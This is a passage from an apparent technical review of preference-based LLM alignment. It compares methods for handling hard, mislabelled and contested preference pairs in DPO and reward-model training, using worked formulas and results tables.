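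In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues compare explicit margins, which come from a reward model's scores, with DPO's implicit margins. They find that the two often contradict each other on the same data, and propose a score that combines them. A pair with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one is a good candidate for extra training, because the reward model's scores clearly support the label and the model in training hasn't learned it.

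### Giving close pairs a different loss

Pang and colleagues suggest that close pairs are useful but that DPO is the wrong way to train on them. They grouped UltraFeedback pairs into three parts by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The win rate fell as the gap shrank.

They blame likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both the loser and the winner less probable. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their changes in log-probability. Suppose β is 0.01, the winner's log-probability falls by 100 and the loser's by 300. The margin is then 0.01 × (−100 + 300) = 2, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13 even though the model has become far less likely to give the better answer.

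Close pairs seem especially prone to this. If the winner is "Canberra." and the loser is "It's Canberra.", making the loser less probable can also make the word they share less probable.

MixDPO, the method that Pang and colleagues propose, trains with DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. On the remaining 7,387 pairs it uses a supervised loss:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log π(each token of the winner).

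T is the number of tokens. This loss makes the winner more probable and ignores the loser. As a result, a wrong label on a close pair also does less harm, because the model imitates a response almost as good as the other one.

The table compares MixDPO with several remedies for likelihood displacement, all on Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
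|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPOP, which penalises DPO when the winner becomes less probable | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO plus a supervised loss on every winner | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| Cal-DPO, another modified loss | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| Dropping the 10% of pairs most likely to cause displacement | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Dropping the 50% most likely to cause it | 6.2% | 11.9% |
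| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

MixDPO did much better than DPO on this benchmark. But every remedy for likelihood displacement did worse than DPO, which makes it doubtful that displacement is why close pairs do harm.

MixDPO's results also depend heavily on the threshold for moving hard pairs to the supervised loss. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, with about half the pairs under the supervised loss, the win rate was 3.8%, no better than before preference training. In another test, they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest to imitate rating mistakes, and the win rate fell to 8.7%.

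With Llama, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 20.4% for DPO. It made small gains on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral and showed almost no change on Arena-Hard.

The supervised loss raised the length-controlled win rate compared with dropping the close pairs, and lowered the raw win rate only slightly. Pang and colleagues say this loss counteracts the long answers that preference training encourages. Its benefit may therefore come partly from controlling length, regardless of its effect on close pairs.

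They also trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had the same rating, so the preference labels were arbitrary. Llama's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 7.6% when both responses were poor and to 6.3% when both were good. Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 1.9% with poor responses and 2.4% with good ones.

### What could explain the conflicting results?

Four of these studies used the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and all four used UltraFeedback:

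| Study | Measure of hardness | Source of labels | Size of trained models | Judge | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Margin under the model in training | AI | 7 and 8 billion | GPT-4 Turbo | Slightly less weight on misranked pairs |
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out loss under models trained on the same data | AI | 3 to 14 billion | ArmoRM and GPT-4 Turbo | Dropping the hardest 40% or 50% |
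| Qi and colleagues | Signed margin under an outside model | Human for SHP, AI for the other three | 2 billion (reward model) and 8 billion | GPT-4o; RewardBench for reward models | Keeping only the hardest 10% |
| Pang and colleagues | Rating gap | AI | 7 and 8 billion | GPT-4.1 | A supervised loss on the closest pairs |

The source of the labels doesn't explain much of the disagreement between the studies, because they disagree even about UltraFeedback. Model size doesn't explain much either, because most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 2-billion-parameter reward model also did better on hard pairs than on random ones, although a small model should have the most trouble with hard pairs.

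The judge is a stronger candidate. Pang and colleagues reran Selective DPO and had GPT-4.1 compare it with DPO in five settings. Each cell again gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one:

| Model and data | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% / 16.8% | 8.9% / 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% / 4.7% | 3.9% / 5.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% / 3.6% | 3.1% / 5.6% |
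| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9% / 12.2% | 3.6% / 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's data | 19.5% / 20.3% | 3.3% / 1.1% |

Selective DPO had the lower length-controlled win rate in three of the five settings, whereas Gao and colleagues had found large gains. In the first row, its raw win rate was nearly twice DPO's, but adjusting for length removed this advantage. The results in the last row are so low that the training run may have failed. The paper also reports Selective DPO's raw win rate with Mistral as 5.5% in one table and 3.7% in another.

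The DPO scores show how much the judge can matter. Gao and colleagues took their Llama-3-8B result for DPO from the SimPO paper, and Pang and colleagues took theirs from the SimPO project's released model. The length-controlled win rate was 18.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 9.4% with GPT-4.1. A gap of a few points between two methods could easily depend on the choice of judge.

How hardness is measured probably matters too. Pang and colleagues' MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% when they measured hardness by the rating gap, 8.8% with the distance between the two responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of their text) and 7.1% with the gap in a reward model's scores. But they used a learning rate ten times lower for the last two, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the measure itself.

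## Can wrong preference labels be corrected?

Dropping a mislabelled pair removes the error but also throws away a comparison that would be useful with its label reversed. Several methods therefore try to repair labels during training. The simplest assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Others estimate that chance separately for each pair, or send some pairs back to human annotators.

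### One flip rate for every pair

Suppose a developer believes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong but doesn't know which ones. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, replaces each label with a mixture of the two possible labels:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

With ε = 0.2, it trains the model as if annotators had chosen the recorded winner 80% of the time. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, subtracts the second term instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

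loss = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtraction cancels the errors on average. For example, on an obvious pair where the model scores the better response 2 points higher, the plain DPO loss is 0.127 if the label is right and 2.127 if it is wrong. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6 = −0.540 for the right label and (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127) / 0.6 = 2.794 for the wrong one. If 80% of such pairs have the right label, the average robust loss is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, exactly the plain DPO loss for the right label.

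Conservative DPO does not correct wrong labels. When 20% of the labels on obvious pairs are wrong, plain DPO settles at a probability of 80% for the better response. Conservative DPO, set to the same 20% error rate, mixes the labels a second time and settles at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but leaves it further from the right answer than plain DPO does.

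Both methods also fit badly when errors cluster on hard pairs. Suppose 600 pairs are obvious and 5% of their labels are wrong, while 400 pairs turn on an obscure fact and 42.5% of their labels are wrong. The overall rate is 20%. If a share s of the labels favours the better response, robust DPO trains the model towards a probability of

(s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, the corrected preference probability is 125% for the obvious pairs. No probability can exceed 100%, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. For the obscure pairs the corrected probability is 62.5%, whereas using their actual error rate of 42.5% would have given 100%. Robust DPO therefore overcorrects the easy pairs and undercorrects the hard ones.

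### A flip probability for each pair

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, calculate how much a correction would have to change the learned margin for one kind of pair. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A, and 20% of all votes then flip by accident. A will be the labelled winner 74% of the time. Plain DPO will learn a margin of log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 in favour of A, and a correction would have to raise it to log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 to match the true preferences.

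Reweighting can correct for wrong labels only if it gives votes for A more weight than votes for B. When 90% of people prefer A but only 74% of the recorded votes favor it, the required ratio is (0.90 / 0.10) / (0.74 / 0.26), or about 3.2. If only 60% of people prefer A and the error rate is the same, the ratio is 1.2. Giving every vote on the pair the same extra weight doesn't change the margin at which training settles. Giving extra weight to labels that conflict with the model's ranking moves the margin in the wrong direction, because once the model ranks A higher, the extra weight goes to votes for B.

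Developers don't know the true shares, so they have to estimate them. FA-DPO, the flipping-aware method from Xu and colleagues, predicts a flip probability εᵢ for each pair. It uses the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO scores. These features are the same whichever response the label favours. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of seeing the recorded label:

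loss = −log [(1 − εᵢ) · σ(m) + εᵢ · σ(−m)].

The table compares the weight that each loss gives a pair when ε is 0.2. A negative weight pushes the model away from the recorded label.

| Loss | Margin −5 | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| FA-DPO | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

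Conservative and robust DPO shift every weight by the same amount, so the labels that most strongly contradict the model still have the most influence. FA-DPO's weight peaks near a margin of −0.7 and falls as the margin becomes more negative, much as RobustBoost reduces the weight of misclassified examples far from the boundary. When a pair's flip probability εᵢ is 0.5, the pair has no effect on training, and above 0.5 its update reverses.

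Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback with a one-billion-parameter model. They first removed pairs with a rating gap of 0.5 or less, then flipped labels according to the pairs' features. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs with their original labels:

| Flipped labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
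| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |

FA-DPO's advantage was smaller when an AI judge compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was 69.8%, compared with 66.6% for conservative DPO and 64.7% for plain DPO.

The set-up suited FA-DPO because a pair's features completely determined whether its label flipped, which gave the method a rule to learn, and because the filter had already removed many of the close pairs. The researchers did make the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. But real annotators don't make mistakes according to a fixed formula, and no one knows whether length, log-probability and DPO score would predict their mistakes nearly as well.

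FA-DPO also needs a good language model to estimate flips, and good flip estimates to train that model. Its proof that the flip predictor converges assumes the language model already predicts the true preferences. In practice, training begins with a warm-up phase. On another dataset with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

### Clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let each pair be clean, flipped or tied, and train on a mixture of three losses:

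- clean: −log σ(m), the ordinary DPO loss
- flipped: −log σ(−m), the DPO loss with the label reversed
- tied: log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when the two scores are equal

The mixture depends on z, the pair's margin minus the recent average margin, divided by the recent standard deviation. With the settings that Cho and colleagues use in most experiments, and if the three states start out equally likely, the shares are proportional to e^(z/0.55), e^(−z/0.55) and e^(−|z|/1.15):

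| z | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 98% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| −0.7 | 6% | 81% | 12% |
| −1.5 | 0.4% | 98% | 2% |

A confidence gate then blends this mixture with plain DPO. When all three shares are equal, the gate leaves only plain DPO. If the starting shares are equal, the tied loss reaches its largest share exactly where the gate removes it. This may be why the tied loss matters little in practice. Removing it lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped loss lowered it to 51.6%.

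Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it can treat a label as probably flipped even when the model's ranking matches that label, if the pair's margin is below average. Suppose the average margin is 1, the standard deviation is 1, and a pair has a margin of 0.3. The positive margin matches the recorded label, but z is −0.7, so PLC-DPO treats the label as probably flipped. At full strength, after the gate, the reversed label gets about 53% of the loss and the recorded label 39%.

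### A reliability for each label

RW-DPO, the method from Luo and colleagues, gives every label a reliability w between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded label is

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

This is FA-DPO's formula with w in place of 1 − εᵢ. At w = 1 the loss is standard DPO. At w = 0.5 the probability is one half regardless of the model's output, so the pair provides no training signal. At w = 0 the label is fully reversed.

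RW-DPO estimates w from the disagreement between the model's prediction and the label, whereas FA-DPO uses features that don't depend on the label. Without a constraint on w, the best fit would reverse every label that differs from the model's prediction, so RW-DPO adds a penalty that is zero at w = 1 and grows as w falls. The penalty levels off, so strong evidence can still outweigh it and fully reverse a label.

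Training begins with plain DPO, then alternates between updating each label's reliability, w, and updating the model. To find w, the method divides each margin by a measure of the margins' spread, without subtracting their average. In the language-model experiments, a label keeps w = 1 unless its scaled margin is below −0.85. For a label with a scaled margin of −2, repeated updates lower w to about 0.64. If the spread is 1, this reduces the pair's weight in training from 0.88 to 0.07.

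With those settings, w can't fall below 0.54, however far the model's margin goes against the label. RW-DPO therefore never reversed a label in the language-model experiments, although it can under other settings. Luo and colleagues chose this cautious version because flipped labels are much harder to identify from a language model's margins than from the margins in their simulations.

### Where do the corrections land?

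Luo and colleagues compared these approaches, apart from FA-DPO, on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with random flips. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two passes and told conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. A reward model called Skywork then judged each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts against those of a DPO model trained on the original labels:

| Flipped labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
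|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as would be expected from the 68% target above. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did about equally well, and neither got worse as the flip rate rose.

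The researchers had flipped the labels themselves, so they could check which pairs each method corrected. They added up the weight each method placed on the reversed label and calculated the share that fell on flipped pairs. For a method that made corrections at random, this share would equal the flip rate.

| Flipped labels | PLC-DPO's correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO's correction on flipped pairs | Flipped labels that RW-DPO doubted | Other labels that RW-DPO doubted |
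|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 31% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 31% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 30% | 13% |

RW-DPO's corrections hit flipped pairs about twice as often as random corrections would have, but the method missed more than two-thirds of the flips. Some of the other labels it flagged may already have been wrong, since nobody had cleaned UltraFeedback first. PLC-DPO's corrections hit flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have.

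This last result conflicts with a measurement by Cho and colleagues, who found that PLC-DPO gave the flipped state an average share of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. They measured the shares over all of training, whereas Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the final model. By the end of a second pass, the model may have learned many of the flipped labels, which would then no longer look suspicious.

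If PLC-DPO's final corrections were no better than random, repaired labels are unlikely to explain its win rate. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also beat plain DPO when no flips were added, which suggests another source of improvement. With 30% flips, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of held-out pairs as labelled and PLC-DPO 61.0%, both below plain DPO's 65.3%. Conservative DPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate. A higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has recovered the original preferences.

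A method can also shift weight away from wrong labels without trying to identify them. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents GAPO, which nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop furthest. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, the flipped pairs got 16.9% less weight on average than the others. Flipped pairs made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, so most of the pairs in that group had not been flipped.

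### Random flips are easier to find than ordinary mistakes

Human labeling mistakes are harder to detect than random flips because more of them occur on close pairs, where a single label provides little information. Random flips often fall on obvious pairs, where they are easy to spot.

In simulations where Luo and colleagues chose which labels to flip, RW-DPO detected errors more reliably when they were obvious. When they flipped only pairs with a true score difference of at least 4.5, it flagged 98% of the flipped labels as doubtful and 0.5% of the others. When they also allowed flips on pairs with a difference as small as 1.5, it flagged 70% of the flipped labels. With settings that permit full reversal, it reversed 85% of the flips in the first case and 27% in the second. At least 98% of the reversals were correct in both cases, so the method rarely reversed sound labels, but it left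 most errors uncorrected when they included less obvious ones.

One of the PLC-DPO experiments flipped labels on what Cho and colleagues call hard pairs, a term they don't define. They report that the share given to the flipped state rose steadily with the flip rate. Most of that share, however, fell on pairs whose labels they had left alone:

| Flipped labels | Average flipped share, flipped pairs | Average flipped share, other pairs | Portion of the total on flipped pairs |
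|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 19% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 35% |

At 5% and 10%, PLC-DPO rated the sound labels as much more likely to be wrong than the flipped ones. This is expected if a hard pair here means one on which the model contradicts the original label, because flipping the label makes it agree with the model, and the pair then looks easy. A pair that an annotator mislabeled also looks easy when the model makes the same mistake.

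### When a model "corrects" sound labels

Suppose a model has learned to prefer long answers, and the better response in a new pair is the short one. The label is right, but the margin is −2. Under plain DPO, the label pulls the model back towards the short answer with a weight of 0.88. If a correction method reverses the label, the pair pushes the model towards the long answer with a weight of 0.12. The margin for the original label falls further, so at the next check that label looks even more likely to be wrong.

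Correction methods can reinforce a model's existing bias. Plain DPO offers some protection against this because it gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model, but correction methods deliberately remove that protection. The model may have brought its bias from earlier training or learned it from annotators who share it. If the bias came from the annotators, most labels support it, and the method "corrects" the few that could have counteracted it.

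Cho and colleagues take several precautions in PLC-DPO. They use plain DPO for the first 7% of training and then phase in the corrections, so the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. The confidence gate limits uncertain corrections, and the model cannot lower its loss by changing the mixture directly.

They then ran three checks:

- With 20% random flips, PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher flipped share than an unaltered pair 73% of the time.
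- Extending the plain DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training left that figure almost unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. If early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves, a longer warm-up should have improved detection more.
- On 8,000 unaltered pairs, they compared the flipped share with the verdicts of a separate reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. PLC-DPO gave a disputed label a higher flipped share than an undisputed one 78% of the time.

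The first two checks show that the method still works when errors are random. But random flips have no pattern, so training on them can't give the model a bias that would hide them. The third check is more relevant because it uses real labels, but its separate reward model, Skywork, also judged most of the win rates. If Skywork and the trained model both favour long answers, reversing labels that favour short ones will raise both the agreement with Skywork and the win rate.

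The gains were smaller with a different judge. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original UltraFeedback labels, PLC-DPO beat DPO in 61.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and 76.9% of Vicuna comparisons when Skywork was the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the figures were 56.8% and 61.3%. The Claude results cover only 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 80 Vicuna prompts, so they are uncertain by about 4 and 5 points respectively, but both are above 50%.

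A tougher test is to make the errors follow a pattern. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature that had nothing to do with the true preferences. They measured the angle between the preference direction a method learned and the true one, where 0° is perfect:

| Flipped labels | DPO | RW-DPO | Training on the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
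| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

RW-DPO recovered little of the performance lost to the flipped labels, even though the researchers had tuned it on a validation set with correct labels. The competing methods did no better on average. In the GAPO paper, Cho and colleagues flipped labels so that shorter responses looked better. At flip rates of 20% and above, a robust variant called Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO, but GAPO still performed well.

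FA-DPO can handle such patterns when its features include the one the errors depend on. But it may then treat sincere preferences as errors. If annotators prefer short answers on one kind of prompt, and the rest of the data favours long ones, FA-DPO may learn that labels on that kind of prompt are usually flipped.

To avoid needing clean labels, Qu and colleagues translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and train the pair weights so that the model's preference stays the same for both versions. This should reduce the influence of labels that make the model erratic. But a model that always prefers the longer answer will still prefer it after translation, so the test can't detect a stable bias.

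### Asking people again

People can supply evidence that the model doesn't already have. RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, comes from Xu and colleagues at Microsoft and UCLA, a different team from the one behind FA-DPO. It starts with a dataset that GPT-4o has labelled and decides which pairs to send to human annotators:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels and sort the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest.
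2. Find the points where the sorted margins stop falling steeply near the top and start falling steeply again near the bottom.
3. Reverse the labels at the very bottom, where the model disagrees as strongly as it agrees with the pairs at the top.
4. Ask people to label the pairs just above those.
5. Train a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times, and on the AI-labelled pairs with higher margins. Leave out the pairs in between.
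6. Repeat the whole process for several rounds, then use the last reward model to relabel the full dataset.

In place of new human annotation, Xu and colleagues revealed the datasets' existing human labels a few at a time. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human ones 74.7% of the time. After RLTHF used 6% of the human labels, its reward model agreed with 89.6% of those in the test set. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the human labels. The improvement per human label was about 16 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF, and 5 times as large on TL;DR.

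The HH-RLHF figure is surprisingly high, given that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs. A reward model would not normally predict held-out votes much better than people do. The labels in this experiment were probably more consistent than votes from new annotators would be, so a developer would probably see a smaller gain.

Human labels were essential to the improvement. Five rounds without them raised agreement on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Using a model to check GPT-4o's labels against their own general pattern can make them more consistent, but it can't reveal that the pattern itself is wrong. Step 3 carries the same risk because no one checks the labels it reverses.

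The researchers also used DPO to train chatbots on the relabelled data. On HH-RLHF, the RLTHF chatbot beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a chatbot trained on every human label. They explain this by saying errors and biases in the human labels also collect near the lower bend in the sorted margins, where RLTHF selects hard pairs for people to judge. Selecting pairs by margin therefore gathers both useful comparisons and likely human mistakes, so the new labels will be less reliable than human labels in general.

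Relabelling helps only where the old labels are wrong more often than the new ones will be. If GPT-4o mislabels half of the pairs near the bottom and people mislabel 40% of them, having people relabel those pairs lowers the error rate from 50% to 40%. If GPT-4o mislabels 25% of another group and people mislabel 40% of it, relabelling raises the error rate from 25% to 40%.

### How much do extra votes help?

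If one vote isn't reliable enough, a developer can collect several and take the majority. Suppose five people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68.

Taking the majority of five independent votes instead of a single vote raises accuracy on hard pairs from 60% to 68%, but costs five times as much. Nine votes would raise it to 73%, and 25 votes to 85%. Five votes are enough to reach 99% on easier pairs, where each vote is right 90% of the time and correction is least needed.

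If a confidently stated falsehood fools most people, each vote might be right only 40% of the time. The majority of five votes would then be right 32% of the time, so extra votes make the label worse. An expert or a fact-checking tool would help more. No number of votes will settle a dispute over a contested pair.

Extra votes on a pair also use up budget that could go to labeling new pairs. Five hundred votes on 100 hard pairs, five votes each, produce about 68 right labels and 32 wrong ones, a surplus of 36. The same number of votes on 500 similar pairs, one vote each, produces 300 right labels and 200 wrong ones, a surplus of 100. If new pairs are easy to find and the errors are scattered, a reward model will usually learn more from the 500 single votes. Repeated votes make more sense for a small validation set or for rare pairs that the developer can't replace.

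### Relabelling hard pairs before giving them more weight

Spending annotations on hard pairs is different from giving those pairs more training weight. A fresh annotation can change a wrong label, while extra weight multiplies the influence of whatever label is already there. Take the earlier example in which 20% of pairs are hard, 40% of the hard pairs have wrong labels, and so do 5% of the easy ones. The table shows how much of the total weight falls on wrong labels:

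| Labels on the hard pairs | Wrong labels among hard pairs | Hard pairs at normal weight | Hard pairs at five times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 40% | 12% | 24% |
| Majority of five votes, each right 60% of the time | 32% | 10% | 20% |
| One expert who is right 90% of the time | 10% | 6% | 8% |

With the expert's labels, a developer can give the hard pairs five times their normal weight and still put a smaller share of the total weight on wrong labels than the original data did at normal weight. The same increase isn't safe with the majority-vote labels.

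RLTHF repeats the hard pairs in training only after people have relabelled them. In a test with four copies of each relabelled pair, agreement on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% after five rounds. When Xu and colleagues used a single copy and also included the doubtful AI-labelled pairs, it reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. They made both changes at once, so the repetition may account for only part of the difference. Eight copies were too many, probably because the model began to overfit to the small set of human labels. The researchers recommend starting with more copies and using fewer as human labels accumulate.

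## What does a reward model learn from pairs on which people disagree?

Suppose 100 people compare a long answer with a short one, and 60 of them prefer the long one. If a developer trains a reward model on all 100 votes, the average loss is

loss = −0.6 · log σ(m) − 0.4 · log σ(−m),

where m is the long answer's score minus the short answer's. The slope of this loss is σ(m) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) equals 0.6. That happens at a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the model then predicts the split correctly.

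If the dataset records only the majority's choice, the label is the same as if all 100 people had agreed, and the second term disappears. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the model moves towards giving the long answer a probability of 100%.

### Extra weight can flatten a dispute or exaggerate it

Counting every vote on this pair five times makes the slope 5 · (σ(m) − 0.6), which is still zero at a gap of 0.41. Constant extra weight therefore doesn't change the gap the model learns if it learns the pair in isolation.

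In practice, pairs share the model's parameters. Suppose a single parameter controls how strongly the model favours the longer answer in two pairs, and 60% of people prefer the longer answer in the first pair and 80% in the second. With equal weights, the model settles at 70% for both pairs. With five times the weight on the first pair, it settles at (5 × 60 + 80) / 6, or about 63%, which is closer to the votes on the first pair but further from the votes on the second.

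A focal factor has an effect even on an isolated pair, because most of the votes it favours come from the minority. The table shows the probability that each loss trains the model to give the majority's choice:

| Votes | All votes, plain loss | All votes, focal factor γ = 1 | All votes, focal factor γ = 2 | Majority label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60% | 56% | 54% | towards 100% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 69% | 63% | towards 100% |
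| 90–10 | 90% | 77% | 69% | towards 100% |

With γ = 1, a model trained on an 80–20 split predicts about 69–31, so it underestimates how much people agree. FocalPO, which reduces the weight of improbable votes, has the opposite effect. At its usual setting of γ = 0.05, it would turn 80–20 into about 82–18.

When a dataset keeps only the majority label for each pair, it has no minority votes that could gain weight. Extra weight on a contested pair then only makes the score gap between the two responses grow faster, which exaggerates how much the annotators agreed. A developer therefore needs to know how a dataset recorded its votes before predicting how upweighting will affect contested pairs.

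Even when a reward model predicts the votes perfectly, the chatbot can give the majority's preferred long answer far more than 60% of the time. In DPO with β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 makes the long answer about 58 times as probable, relative to the short one, as it was before training. If the two started out equally likely, the trained model would pick the long one 98% of the time.

### Do reward models notice disagreement?

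Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested each model on 500 held-out pairs.

One HelpSteer2 model learned to predict combined ratings on the 1-to-5 scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.22 on contested pairs. On the most contested pairs, where each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better, the average gap was 1.34. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 0.86, so the model scored contested pairs more like agreed pairs than like ties.

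Training on every vote made the models less decisive, including on pairs where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model gave its favoured response an average probability of 79% on these pairs when trained on majority labels and 67% when trained on all votes.

To test whether the models could at least detect disagreement, Zhang and colleagues treated a small score gap as a sign of a contested pair. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and a much larger one, Nemotron, scored 0.40, so looking for small gaps was slightly worse than guessing.

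A single score has an obvious limitation here, because a small gap could mean that nobody cares which response wins or that people care a lot and disagree. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Two pairs with the same average difference can then produce very different votes:

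| | Close pair | Contested pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| A significantly better | 0% | 27% |
| A slightly better | 25% | 19% |
| Tie | 74% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 0.4% | 16% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 18% |

This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, about 0.16 above the standard model trained on majority labels, and predicted individual preferences equally well. On HelpSteer2, the best result was 0.648, from a model that predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5. That is also a gain of 0.16, but the model still ranks a random contested pair below a random agreed one 35% of the time. A developer who used it to keep contested pairs out of an upweighted set would still include many of them.

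PLC-DPO lets each pair be clean, flipped or tied, but its tie weight rises only slightly when annotators disagree. Cho and colleagues report that on MultiPref this weight averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divergent ones and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The clean and flipped losses still make up about 91% of the mixture for divergent pairs, and both train the model to prefer one of the responses.

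### Pooled votes rank responses by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which in this setting is the average share of votes a response wins against the alternatives.

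When the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted number of wins for each response matches the actual number, apart from a small correction for regularisation. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same rivals, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can differ from average utility. Three equally common types of reader compare a short, a medium and a long summary. The first three rows below show how much each type values each summary. The Borda count here assumes that readers always vote for the summary they value more and split evenly when they value both equally.

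| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who like brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
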